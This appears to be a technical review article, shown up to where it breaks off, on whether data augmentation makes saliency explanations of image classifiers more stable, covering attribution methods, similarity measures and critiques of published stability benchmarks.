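# Does Data Augmentation Make Saliency Explanations More Robust?

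## Saliency maps, data augmentation and two kinds of robustness

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a class, such as "dog" or "ambulance". A saliency map gives each pixel or region of the picture a score meant to show how much it mattered to that prediction, and software usually draws the scores as a heatmap. Developers commonly use data augmentation, which means training a classifier on altered copies of its pictures (rotated, brightened, noisy) so that such changes don't alter its predictions. Nothing in how data augmentation works guarantees that it will also make the saliency maps more stable, although one might expect it to.

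Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog" with a probability of 0.95, and the heatmap is brightest on the dog's head. After the photograph is rotated by ten degrees, the classifier still returns "dog", with a probability of 0.94, but the heatmap is brightest on the hind legs. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a flip or rotation can leave the class unchanged while the evidence shifts to a different or even irrelevant region. But the network may have used the head in both pictures, and the heatmap may have changed because the procedure for drawing it is unstable. The heatmaps alone are not enough to tell which of these happened.

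### How a map comes out of a network

A neural network classifier turns an image $x$ into one number per class, $z_1(x), \dots, z_C(x)$, known as logits. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}}$$

Most explanation methods, which compute a saliency map from a model and an input, start from the logit of the predicted class, written here as $f(x)$. The probability is less convenient because it can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. The input gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$ is the list of partial derivatives of $f$, one for each colour value of each pixel. Each entry is the rate at which the logit would rise if that value rose slightly. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture, the list has 150,528 entries.

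The oldest method discussed here, from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), uses this list directly. The paper starts from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of a weight shows how important its pixel is. Close to any given image, a linear function approximates a deep network, and the gradient supplies the weights. The saliency map shows the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, taking the largest of the three channels' values in colour images.

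Input x Gradient multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, read the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a linear example to show how the multiplication changes what the map measures. Suppose a person's capital in ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The second investment matters far more by the gradient. But if the person put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the contributions are 1,050 and 100, so the first contributes more. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the contribution a global one.

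Both methods can miss a pixel that plainly mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU, the most common nonlinearity in image networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is therefore zero, and so is Input x Gradient, although the output would be 0 without the input. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, usually a black image, to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

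$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over half of the path and 0 over the other half, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in output. In general, the scores add up to the change in output, $F(x) - F(x')$, a property known as completeness.

Guided Backpropagation, introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), changes how the gradient travels back through the network. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU blocks the signal wherever its input was negative. Guided Backpropagation also blocks the signal wherever the returning signal is negative, which removes the influence of neurons that would lower the score. An older method, Deconvolution, applies only this additional block. Guided Backpropagation produces sharper maps, but they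 are no longer true gradients of anything the network computes.

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) divides the prediction score among the inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, pass the score back one layer at a time while keeping its total constant. In the simplest version, each neuron's share is proportional to what it contributed in the forward pass. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and received 3 from one input and 1 from another, it passes back 6 and 2. There are several such rules, and Ancona and colleagues proved that a basic one, epsilon-LRP, gives exactly the same map as Input x Gradient when ReLU is the network's only nonlinearity. Because the choice of rule affects the map, users often combine different rules in different layers, which is called a composite.

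Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) traces gradients back only as far as the last convolutional layer, not to the pixels. That layer holds a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some kind of visual content at each location. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid to get one weight per grid, adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the picture. In VGG and AlexNet the grid measures 14 by 14, so each cell corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide, and the result is a map of regions more than of pixels.

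### What augmentation trains

Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The geometry of invariant learning*, describe augmentation as adding transformed copies of the training data that keep their labels. A slightly turned dog is still a dog, so the turned picture is a free additional example. The usual alterations, many of which *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) catalogues, fall into a few families:

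| Family | Examples | Label of the altered picture |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | rotation, flipping, translation, shearing | unchanged |
| Colour and light | brightness, contrast, gamma correction | unchanged |
| Noise and erasing | random black and white pixels, a blanked-out rectangle | unchanged |
| Mixing | MixUp (two pictures overlaid), CutMix (a patch of one pasted into another) | mixed in the same proportion |

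Under MixUp, for instance, a picture that is 70% dog and 30% cat gets a label that is 70% "dog" and 30% "cat". Developers can pick the alterations by hand or have an algorithm choose them. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) describes one such algorithm, AutoAugment, which learned a policy over geometric and colour changes.

In practice the training program does not store all the copies. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, set out the standard procedure. At each step the program draws a small batch of training pictures, applies a freshly drawn random alteration to each, computes the loss on the altered pictures and adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. For alterations that keep the label, this amounts to minimizing an average over the possible alterations $t$ of every picture $x_i$ with label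 $y_i$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_t\Big[L\big(\theta;\, t(x_i),\, y_i\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $L$ is the loss, typically the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the right label. This expression doesn't include the saliency map. In the rotated dog example, suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 on both copies. The loss on each is about 0.05, whether the network relies on the head in both copies or on the head in one and the hind legs in the other.

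A loss that took the saliency map into account would need another term. Jiao and colleagues give its general form as a penalty, multiplied by an adjustable strength $\lambda$, that grows as the map of the transformed picture departs from the transformed map of the original. Neither ordinary augmentation nor the standard form of adversarial training includes such a penalty. Adversarial training replaces the random alteration with the small alteration that raises the loss most.

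Augmentation may still affect saliency maps without a term for them. It changes the weights, which determine the gradients, and nearly all the methods above depend on the gradients or on the weights themselves. Steadier maps could well be a by-product, but only if networks that classify altered pictures correctly also tend to do so for stable reasons, which has to be tested empirically.

### Invariance, equivariance and the two robustnesses

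Classification robustness is how little the predicted class or its probability changes when the input changes. Explanation robustness, also called stability, is how little the saliency map changes beyond what one should expect. Some alterations to the input should change the map.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, make the expectation precise with two properties. A function is invariant under a transformation $t$ if transforming the input leaves its output unchanged, as when $f(t(x)) = f(x)$ for a classifier $f$. It is equivariant if its output transforms along with the input, as when $e(t(x)) = t(e(x))$ for a saliency map $e$. They argue that if a classifier gives the same output for a picture and its shifted copy, it must be relying on the same content in both, so the highlighted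 area should shift with that content.

A nine-pixel picture can show both properties. Suppose the grid on the left is the map of the original picture. The other two grids are the maps we should expect after brightening the picture and after flipping it left to right.

```
Original        Brightened      Flipped
8  2  0         8  2  0         0  2  8
5  1  0         5  1  0         0  1  5
0  0  0         0  0  0         0  0  0
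```

Brightening the picture moves nothing in it, so the map should be invariant, with every score staying where it is. The flip moves the content that scored 8 to the top right corner, so the 8 should move there too. If the method returned the original grid for the flipped picture, the two maps would match number for number, but the 8 would now mark background. Comparing the first grid directly with the third would show a large change even though the method worked exactly as it should. Anyone who measures stability under a flip therefore has to flip one of the maps before comparing them.

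Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, expect explanations to be invariant to changes in brightness, hue and saturation, and equivariant to rotation, translation and scaling. In practice, the geometric cases are less exact than the toy flip. After a ten-degree rotation, most pixels land between the points of the original grid and some corners leave the frame, so even an ideal method's maps would match only approximately, and only on the part that both pictures share.

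The expectation also depends on what the classifier does. *COSE* (2023), a proposed metric for saliency methods, requires equivalent maps where the model's output stays the same and different maps where it changes. If brightening the photograph changes the prediction from "dog" to "wolf", an unchanged map is suspicious. Some cases fall between these two, because a network trained with augmentation is usually only roughly invariant. A drop in probability from 0.95 to 0.80 may reflect a real difference in what the network relies on, and the map should then change somewhat. For erasing and mixing, it is harder to say how the map should change. Blanking out the dog's head should shift the saliency scores to other regions, but there is no simple rule for which ones.

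### Why stability matters, and why it is not enough

Sundararajan and colleagues describe how a network that predicts a condition from a scan could use a saliency map to show the doctor which part of the scan led to the prediction, which would help the doctor understand the model's strengths and weaknesses. But if the patient lies slightly differently for a second scan, the network might return the same diagnosis and highlight other tissue, leaving the doctor with no obvious way to decide which map to believe. Tětková and Hansen found in a direct test that explanations are typically less stable than predictions. They consider this kind of failure more concerning than deliberate attacks on explanations, because rotations and similar changes happen unintentionally all the time.

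Still, a saliency map needs more than stability. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) lists stability separately from sparsity (concentration on few pixels) and faithfulness (how well the map reflects what the model actually uses). A stable map can easily be worthless. For example, a method that ignored the network and always highlighted a disc in the middle of the picture would be perfectly invariant under brightness changes and perfectly equivariant under flips and rotations about the centre, but its maps would contain no information about the network.

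Testing faithfulness requires altering the picture. In pixel flipping, a common test, the experimenter blacks out the highest-scored pixels first and records how far the probability of the class falls. A steep fall suggests that those pixels mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to this type of evaluation because a picture with many altered pixels may look like nothing in the training data, and the probability may fall for that reason alone. They also found it hard in general to separate the model's errors from those of the explanation method.

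The same difficulty applies to unstable maps. The rotated dog's map may have moved because the method is noisy, in which case a steadier method would be an improvement. But if the network switched from the head to the hind legs, the moving map was faithful and the fault lies in the network. A method that highlighted the head in both pictures would then raise measured stability but hide the switch. Jiao and colleagues similarly point out that a model may learn during training to produce matching maps while its predictions still depend on different evidence, particularly if the maps were not faithful to begin with.

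## How stability is measured, and what tests of pretrained models found

The easiest way to find out how often saliency maps change while predictions stay the same is to test pretrained networks. The experimenter alters an image, checks that the prediction hasn't changed, aligns the maps for the original and altered images, and scores how similar they are. A poor choice at any of these steps can make stable maps look unstable or hide real instability.

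### Altering the picture and checking the prediction

An alteration may be too weak to reveal anything, or so strong that the network should treat the picture differently. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) looked for the range in between by adding random noise to pictures. At noise levels between 0.005 and 0.025, accuracy fell only mildly, but the correlation between the saliency maps from before and after adding noise fell a great deal.

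This is the simplest example of the gap between the two kinds of robustness, although accuracy and correlation aren't on a common scale. Accuracy depends only on which class ranks first, so the logits can shift a good deal without changing it. A correlation over tens of thousands of pixel scores changes with every shift in those scores. The two curves would therefore differ somewhat even with a fairly stable explanation method.

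Because a map should change along with the predicted class, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, compute stability scores only for pairs with an unchanged prediction. They keep a picture $x$ and its altered copy $t(x)$ only if the same class has the largest output for both:

$$\arg\max_c z_c(x) = \arg\max_c z_c(t(x))$$

A pair passes this filter even if the probability of "dog" drops from 0.95 to 0.40, as long as no other class overtakes it. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar mention a stricter version that limits the change in confidence, but leave its effect as an open question. Other researchers keep every pair and adjust for changes in the prediction. Some divide explanation stability by prediction stability. Others use Relative Output Stability, which divides the change in the map by the change in the model's output.

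Filtering can distort comparisons between networks because each network's average may cover different pictures. Suppose network A keeps its prediction on 600 of 1,000 altered pictures, with an average map similarity of 0.70. Network B, trained with more augmentation, keeps its prediction on the same 600 and on 300 harder ones. Its map similarity averages 0.72 on the shared pictures and 0.50 on the additional ones, so its overall average is 0.65. Network B scores lower overall even though its maps are more stable on the shared pictures. Comparing the networks only on pairs that pass the filter for both avoids this problem.

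### Lining up the two maps

The experimenter can compare the two maps directly after noise, brightness changes or JPEG compression, but must first align one map with the other after a flip, shift or rotation. For example, the nine-pixel map from the previous section (8, 2, 0 in the top row, 5, 1, 0 in the middle and zeros at the bottom) has a correlation of −0.36 with its mirror image, and of 1 once the experimenter flips the mirror image back.

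After most rotations and many shifts, the software also has to interpolate between pixels, and this alone lowers the score. Take a map made of pure pixel noise, in which every score is independent of its neighbours and has variance $\sigma^2$. Now shift the map by half a pixel to the right and half a pixel down. Bilinear interpolation, the usual choice, gives each new pixel the average of the four old pixels around it:

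$$b = \tfrac{1}{4}(a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4)$$

The variance of this average is $\sigma^2/4$, so its standard deviation is $\sigma/2$. Its covariance with any one of the four old pixels is also $\sigma^2/4$. The correlation between the shifted map and the original is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma^2/4}{\sigma \cdot \sigma/2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

In a real test, the experimenter compares a new, sharp map computed from the shifted picture with a map that interpolation has blurred. Even if both contained the same noise pattern, the score could not rise much above 0.5. A reader who didn't know this might think a score of 0.5 meant that half of the explanation had changed.

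The size of the loss depends on how fine-grained the map is. If the noise comes in flat squares $w$ pixels wide, the same calculation gives a correlation of $1 - 1/(2w)$. That is 0.5 for single pixels but 0.98 for squares 32 pixels wide, the size of one Grad-CAM cell when a network's last layer is a 7 by 7 grid and the picture is 224 pixels wide. Resampling therefore lowers the correlation a lot for gradient maps and very little for Grad-CAM, so comparing the two without accounting for this will favour Grad-CAM for reasons unrelated to the network.

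A simple control is to transform a map, transform it back and compare the result with the original. This uses no network or second picture, so any loss comes from interpolation and from content that left the frame. For the noise map above, shifting half a pixel each way gives a correlation of 2/3. The control isn't an exact ceiling for the test, because it resamples the map twice and compares it with itself, but it shows how much fine detail each method's maps stand to lose. The transformation itself could explain most of the loss in a stability score of 0.6 if the control is 0.67, but very little of it if the control is 0.99.

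### Scoring the similarity

Once the maps are in line, the most common measure is the Pearson correlation, which for two maps $a$ and $b$ is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

Pearson correlation is unaffected by a uniform change in the scores, such as doubling all of them, but a handful of extreme pixels can dominate it. Spearman correlation replaces each score with its rank before applying the same formula, so extreme pixels have less influence. But most pixels in a typical map have scores close to zero, so the result depends mostly on the order of these background pixels, which may be close to arbitrary.

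Top-$k$ overlap compares only the $k$ highest-scored pixels in each map. Its usual form, the Jaccard index, divides the number of pixels that appear in both sets by the number that appear in at least one. Swapping the 8 and the 5 in the nine-pixel map gives a Pearson correlation of 0.86 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the old and new maps. The overlap is 0 for the single top pixel and 1 for the top two. Which measure matters depends on whether the user of the map cares about the brightest spot or the general area.

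Structural similarity (SSIM), which engineers developed to judge image quality, compares the maps within small windows. With local means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, it is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. In a window where both maps are flat and equally dark, the formula gives 1. Two maps that each highlight a few pixels in different places can therefore get a high average, because they agree about the empty background.

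Measured stability also depends on how the scores are processed before the two maps are compared. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) takes the absolute value of every score, so a pixel that switches from supporting the class to opposing it just as strongly looks unchanged. *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues) keeps only positive scores, so the same pixel disappears from the second map.

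### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

FASS, a benchmark Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar published in April 2026, is the broadest of these tests that keep only cases where the prediction is unchanged. It covers Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and two other explanation methods. GradientSHAP averages gradients over randomly sampled points, and LIME hides random patches of the picture and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses. The benchmark applies these methods to three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny) and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which cuts the picture into patches and combines information across all of them. The roughly 70,000 pictures come from ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and COCO (everyday scenes).

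The test alters each picture in five ways, each at one fixed strength: a rotation by 15 degrees, a shift by 20 pixels, a 1.5-fold increase in brightness, random noise, and JPEG compression at quality 40. The score for a pair is the unweighted average of SSIM, Spearman correlation and the Jaccard overlap of the top 100 entries. Grad-CAM was the most stable method for every network and dataset. On ImageNet, its average was 0.722, compared with 0.457 for Integrated Gradients, 0.429 for GradientSHAP and 0.332 for LIME.

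The components of the composite score are easy to misread. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescale the Spearman correlation from a range of −1 to 1 onto a range of 0 to 1, so two unrelated maps get 0.5. On ImageNet, the rescaled value of 0.603 for Integrated Gradients corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.21, while Grad-CAM's 0.966 corresponds to 0.93. A Jaccard overlap of 0.06 for Integrated Gradients means that about 11 of the top 100 entries are the same in both maps, against about 48 for Grad-CAM. The SSIM of Integrated Gradients looks respectable at 0.71, but the set of most important pixels in its maps is far less stable than the composite score suggests.

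The rotation and the shift raise a more serious problem. All three formulas compare the map of the original picture directly with the map of the altered one, and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe no step that turns or shifts either map back. They write that geometric alterations "break pixel-wise alignment" between the maps, and they count the result as instability. By this standard, a perfectly equivariant method would fail. A rotation by 15 degrees moves a point 60 pixels from the centre by about 16 pixels, or half a Grad-CAM cell. A Grad-CAM map therefore still overlaps heavily with its rotated copy, but the fine pattern of a gradient map no longer matches at all.

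The comparison under noise doesn't have this problem, since noise moves nothing. The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* reports the scores for each network, and averaging them over the four networks gives the following for ImageNet:

| Explanation method | Score under rotation | Score under noise |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.48 | 0.58 |
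| LIME | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| *Pairs with an unchanged prediction* | *55%* | *71%* |

Grad-CAM still leads under noise, so missing alignment can't explain all of its lead. The size of the lead varies a lot by network, though. Grad-CAM scores 0.88 and Integrated Gradients 0.64 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.82 and 0.77 on ViT-B/16.

The claim that rotation always changes saliency maps more than noise does is weaker. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar call this finding robust across all methods and datasets, but the scores in the supplement contradict it. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients averages 0.44 under rotation and 0.42 under noise, and GradientSHAP also scores higher under rotation. Rotation therefore changed these maps less than noise did, even though the rotated maps were not aligned with the originals.

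The counts of unchanged predictions are also inconsistent. The main paper reports that networks keep their prediction on only 0.1% of shifted pictures, 0.8% of brightened ones and 1.0% of compressed ones, averaged over all networks and datasets, yet it gives an average of 63.3% for ImageNet. According to the supplement, only rotation and noise leave a substantial number of ImageNet predictions unchanged, and the average for those two is 63.3%. The average for all five alterations is about 25%. The averages for the other two datasets appear to include all five, and on that basis ImageNet falls slightly below COCO. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's conclusion that predictions are most stable on ImageNet therefore rests on averages that cover different sets of alterations.

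Other figures are also inconsistent. The main paper reports that an average of 30.9% of predictions survive rotation. The supplement's figures average 49.3%, or 30.9% only if ImageNet is counted as zero. Grad-CAM's ImageNet average is 0.722, but the lowest score the same paper reports for any single network is 0.790. The paper also reports that the smallest set of usable pairs contains 553, but fewer than 0.1% of 40,000 ImageNet pictures would be fewer than 40.

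I also doubt that a shift of 20 pixels changes nearly every prediction. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suspect that the black border left by the shift is the cause. But the shift blackens about 9% of the frame and the rotation about 10%, and 36% to 68% of ImageNet predictions stay the same after the rotation, depending on the network. JPEG compression doesn't usually change nearly every prediction either. In Repetto and colleagues' study of skin images, a ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 0.91 on clean pictures and 0.77 on compressed ones, so it must have classified at least 68% of the pictures correctly both before and after compression. The compression settings and data differ, but a fault in how the FASS code applied three of its alterations seems more likely to me than networks changing nearly every prediction in response to them.

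The predictions on CIFAR-10 and COCO mean little. For CIFAR-10, the networks kept their 1,000 ImageNet classes. For COCO, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar replaced the final layer with a new one for 80 kinds of object and did no fine-tuning on the dataset, so that layer was probably untrained. The ImageNet result under noise remains fairly solid. When the predicted class stayed the same, the maps of all four methods still changed, and those of Grad-CAM changed least.

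### Other networks, methods and measures

Grad-CAM's first place in FASS depends partly on which methods it was compared with. *CF-CAM* (2025) tested it under increasing noise against two of its descendants, Grad-CAM++ and Smooth Grad-CAM++, and the paper's own new variant. Grad-CAM was the least stable of the four, and the new variant was the most stable. This result is compatible with the FASS ranking because FASS included no other method of this family.

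Stability also depends on the type of network. In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 explanation methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers or hybrids, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Their stability measure, Max-Sensitivity, is the largest change in the map across three slightly perturbed copies of a picture, so lower values mean more stable maps. They don't mention excluding copies that changed the network's prediction. Grad-CAM scored 0.27 on the convolutional network, ResNet-50, and 0.20 on Swin-B, a transformer whose patches exchange information only within local windows. It scored 1.94 on ViT-B/16, and 1.19 and 1.70 on two networks with "linear" attention, which needs less computation.

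The ViT-B/16 figure depends on the software. When Nishankar and colleagues reran Grad-CAM on 100 pictures with their own minimal implementation, the average was 0.27 instead of 1.94, about the same as for a convolutional network. They mention this as a caveat about reproducibility. It is a large one, because the sevenfold difference between implementations is bigger than most differences between methods in the benchmark.

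Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 was unstable in both versions, with averages of 17.2 and 18.1. This method weights each location by a ratio of higher-order derivatives, and Nishankar and colleagues argue that the denominator can come close to zero when every patch influences every other. A few pictures then produce very large changes. In the rerun, the median was 2.0 and the worst picture scored 523. The median is a safer summary than the average for a measure with no upper limit. Attention rollout, which multiplies the network's attention weights through its layers, was the steadiest method on ViT-B/16. It scored 0.09, but its maps were nearly flat and located objects poorly, much like the disc that is always in the middle of the picture.

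Repetto and colleagues show how much the choice of similarity measure matters. They fine-tuned eight networks on medical pictures and applied three realistic alterations: lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise. None of these moves the content, so the saliency maps can be compared without realigning them. They compared the maps by SSIM, by straight-line distance between the lists of scores, and by a new measure of their own. The new measure averages each map over squares of 3 by 3 pixels, rescales it to sum to one and computes how closely the two resulting distributions agree. It therefore tolerates a highlight that moves to a neighbouring pixel, but not one that moves across the picture.

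For ResNet-50 on compressed skin images, the ranking of two saliency methods depended on the measure. Grad-CAM++ scored higher than SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture, in both SSIM (0.78 against 0.61) and the new measure (0.83 against 0.77). SmoothGrad did better on distance, where lower is better (9.6 against 25.9). The ranking also changed with the measure among the transformers. On ViT, LibraGrad scored higher in the new measure (0.79 against 0.59), but AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, scored higher in SSIM (0.76 against 0.42).

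Repetto and colleagues averaged over all test pictures, including those whose prediction changed. This weakens the JPEG compression results, because accuracy fell to between 0.72 and 0.83. The results for lower contrast are more informative. ConvNeXt's accuracy stayed at 0.93, but the SSIM between its Grad-CAM maps before and after the change was only 0.60. ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 0.90 and an SSIM of 0.92. The stability of Grad-CAM maps therefore differed widely between two networks that were about equally accurate on the lower-contrast pictures.

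Can one then say that one network has steadier explanations than another? Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that one can't without naming the explanation method. Their experiment altered the network and left the pictures alone. They trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and compared the maps from an early stage of training with those from a late stage, using only the 2,430 pictures that all three classified correctly at both stages. This avoids the selection problem described above. The measure was the overlap of the highlighted areas:

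| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 was the most stable network with LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each location separately, while DenseNet201 was the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Only these top two networks traded places, and ResNet50V2 was the least stable with both methods, so the ranking did not completely reverse, as Elangovan and Ting claim it did.

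InceptionV3's lead of 0.078 under LayerCAM is also less secure than it looks, because the results for each disease show that it comes entirely from tuberculosis. The averages weight rare diseases more heavily, so tuberculosis gets more than half of the total weight although it makes up only 4.2% of the test pictures. In the paper's significance tests, the difference is only 0.019, which Elangovan and Ting class as negligible.

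Elangovan and Ting also report the Pearson correlation between the early and late maps in the same experiment. Under both explanation methods, this correlation puts the three networks in the opposite order from the overlap. With LayerCAM, ResNet50V2 has the highest correlation (0.40) and InceptionV3 the lowest (0.22). One possible reason for the reversal is that the overlap counts every pixel above a fifth of the maximum as highlighted, so two broad highlights can share most of their area even if the pattern inside them has changed completely. The result of comparing networks with and without augmentation may likewise depend on which method and measure the experimenter picks.

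In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, Tan instead tests whether the prediction and the map react to the same parts of the picture. Tan divides each picture into small patches, hides random sets of them thousands of times, and records how much the predicted probability changes and how well the new map correlates with the original. This gives each patch one score for its effect on the prediction and another for its effect on the map. The final result is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores, which is close to zero for a random map.

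On handwritten digits, nearly all methods scored above 0.6. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 that was 93.2% accurate, DeepLift (which compares the network's activations with those for a reference picture) scored highest at 0.351. Grad-CAM scored 0.052 and LRP −0.012, about as low as random maps. A map may therefore be stable partly because it doesn't respond to what drives the prediction. Grad-CAM was probably at a disadvantage on CIFAR-10, because ResNet-18's last layer has very few cells for a picture 32 pixels wide. It did relatively well when Tan tested a vision transformer on ImageNet. Tan acknowledges that hiding patches creates pictures unlike any in the training data, an objection that also applies to pixel flipping.

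### What augmentation the tested networks had seen

These studies are relevant to augmentation only if the networks were trained with it. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar started from standard ImageNet weights, and Nishankar and colleagues used public weights from the software library timm. Neither paper lists the augmentations used to produce these weights. Training on ImageNet usually includes at least random crops and left-right flips, and the recipes for ConvNeXt and vision transformers commonly add stronger augmentations, such as MixUp and CutMix. Most of the tested networks were therefore very probably trained with some augmentation, and their saliency maps still changed under alterations that didn't change the prediction.

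This makes it unlikely that ordinary augmentation is enough to make saliency maps fully stable, but it is weaker evidence about any particular alteration. A network trained on crops and flips may never have been trained on heavy noise or JPEG compression, and its maps might be steadier under the changes it was trained on. Checking this would require the training recipe for each set of weights and a test that uses the same alterations.

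Even if the training recipes were fully reported, comparing pretrained networks could not measure the effect of augmentation. In FASS, the Integrated Gradients maps of ViT-B/16 were steadier under noise than those of ResNet-50, by 0.77 to 0.64. Vision transformers usually receive heavier augmentation, but the two networks also differ in architecture and often in training length and other settings, any of which could explain the gap. Nishankar and colleagues found the opposite order, with the ResNet-50 maps steadier at a Max-Sensitivity of 0.89 against 1.11 (lower is steadier). Isolating the effect of augmentation requires training the same network several times with different amounts of augmentation and keeping everything else the same.

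## A direct test: the same network trained with more and with less augmentation

In 2023 Tětková and Hansen trained three networks from scratch on ImageNet, each once with more augmentation and once with less, and measured how much each version's saliency maps changed when the test images changed. They concluded, "Training with data augmentation does not reduce this problem." This is the most direct test of the question so far, but even the versions with less augmentation were trained with a good deal of it, and they reported the comparison only as a ratio that can hide an improvement.

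### The networks, the pictures and the alterations

The three networks, ResNet50, VGG16 and EfficientNetV2 small, were all convolutional. For the "full" version, the one with more augmentation, Tětková and Hansen used TrivialAugment, which Müller and Hutter (2021) designed to need no tuning. For each training picture, it randomly picks one alteration from a fixed list and a strength at which to apply it. Tětková and Hansen chose its "Wide" setting, which allows stronger alterations than the usual one. The "limited" version left out TrivialAugment.

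They drew 500 pictures at random from across the ImageNet classes and kept those that each network classified correctly when unaltered. That left 391 for the full ResNet50 and 385 for the limited one. They then changed each picture in six ways: brightness, hue, saturation, rotation, scaling and translation. For each alteration, they chose a range wide enough that the probability of the right class fell by an average of at least 10% at one end or the other. The rotations, for example, ran from −18 to +18 degrees. These ranges make the six alterations roughly comparable, because each one disturbs the prediction about equally.

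Eight explanation methods produced the maps: plain gradients, Input x Gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution and three LRP composites. The test did not include Grad-CAM. The LRP composites differ mainly in how they treat negative contributions in the convolutional layers. EpsilonPlusFlat ignores negative contributions, EpsilonGammaBox gives positive ones some extra weight, and EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat doubles the positive ones and subtracts the negative ones.

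### How the score works

Tětková and Hansen divided each range into equal steps and made one altered copy of the picture per step. For every copy they recorded the probability $p$ of the right class and the Pearson correlation $r$ between the copy's map and the original map. For rotation, scaling and translation, they transformed the original map in the same way before comparing, and they ignored any area that the two pictures didn't share. FASS lacks this alignment, which spoils its rotation scores.

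Plotting $p$ and $r$ against the strength $m$ of the alteration gives two curves. Tětková and Hansen shift each curve up so that it equals 1 at $m=0$, where the picture is unaltered, and compute the area under it as a share of the largest possible area. For a range from $M$ to $N$, the area for a curve $g$ and the final score $S$ are

$$A(g) = \frac{1}{N-M}\int_M^N \big[g(m) + 1 - g(0)\big]\,dm, \qquad S = \frac{A(r)}{A(p)}$$

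Here is an invented case. A network gives the unaltered picture of a dog a probability of 0.95, and turning the picture left or right has the same effect:

| Rotation | 0° | 6° | 12° | 18° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "dog" | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Shifted probability | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Correlation of the maps | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

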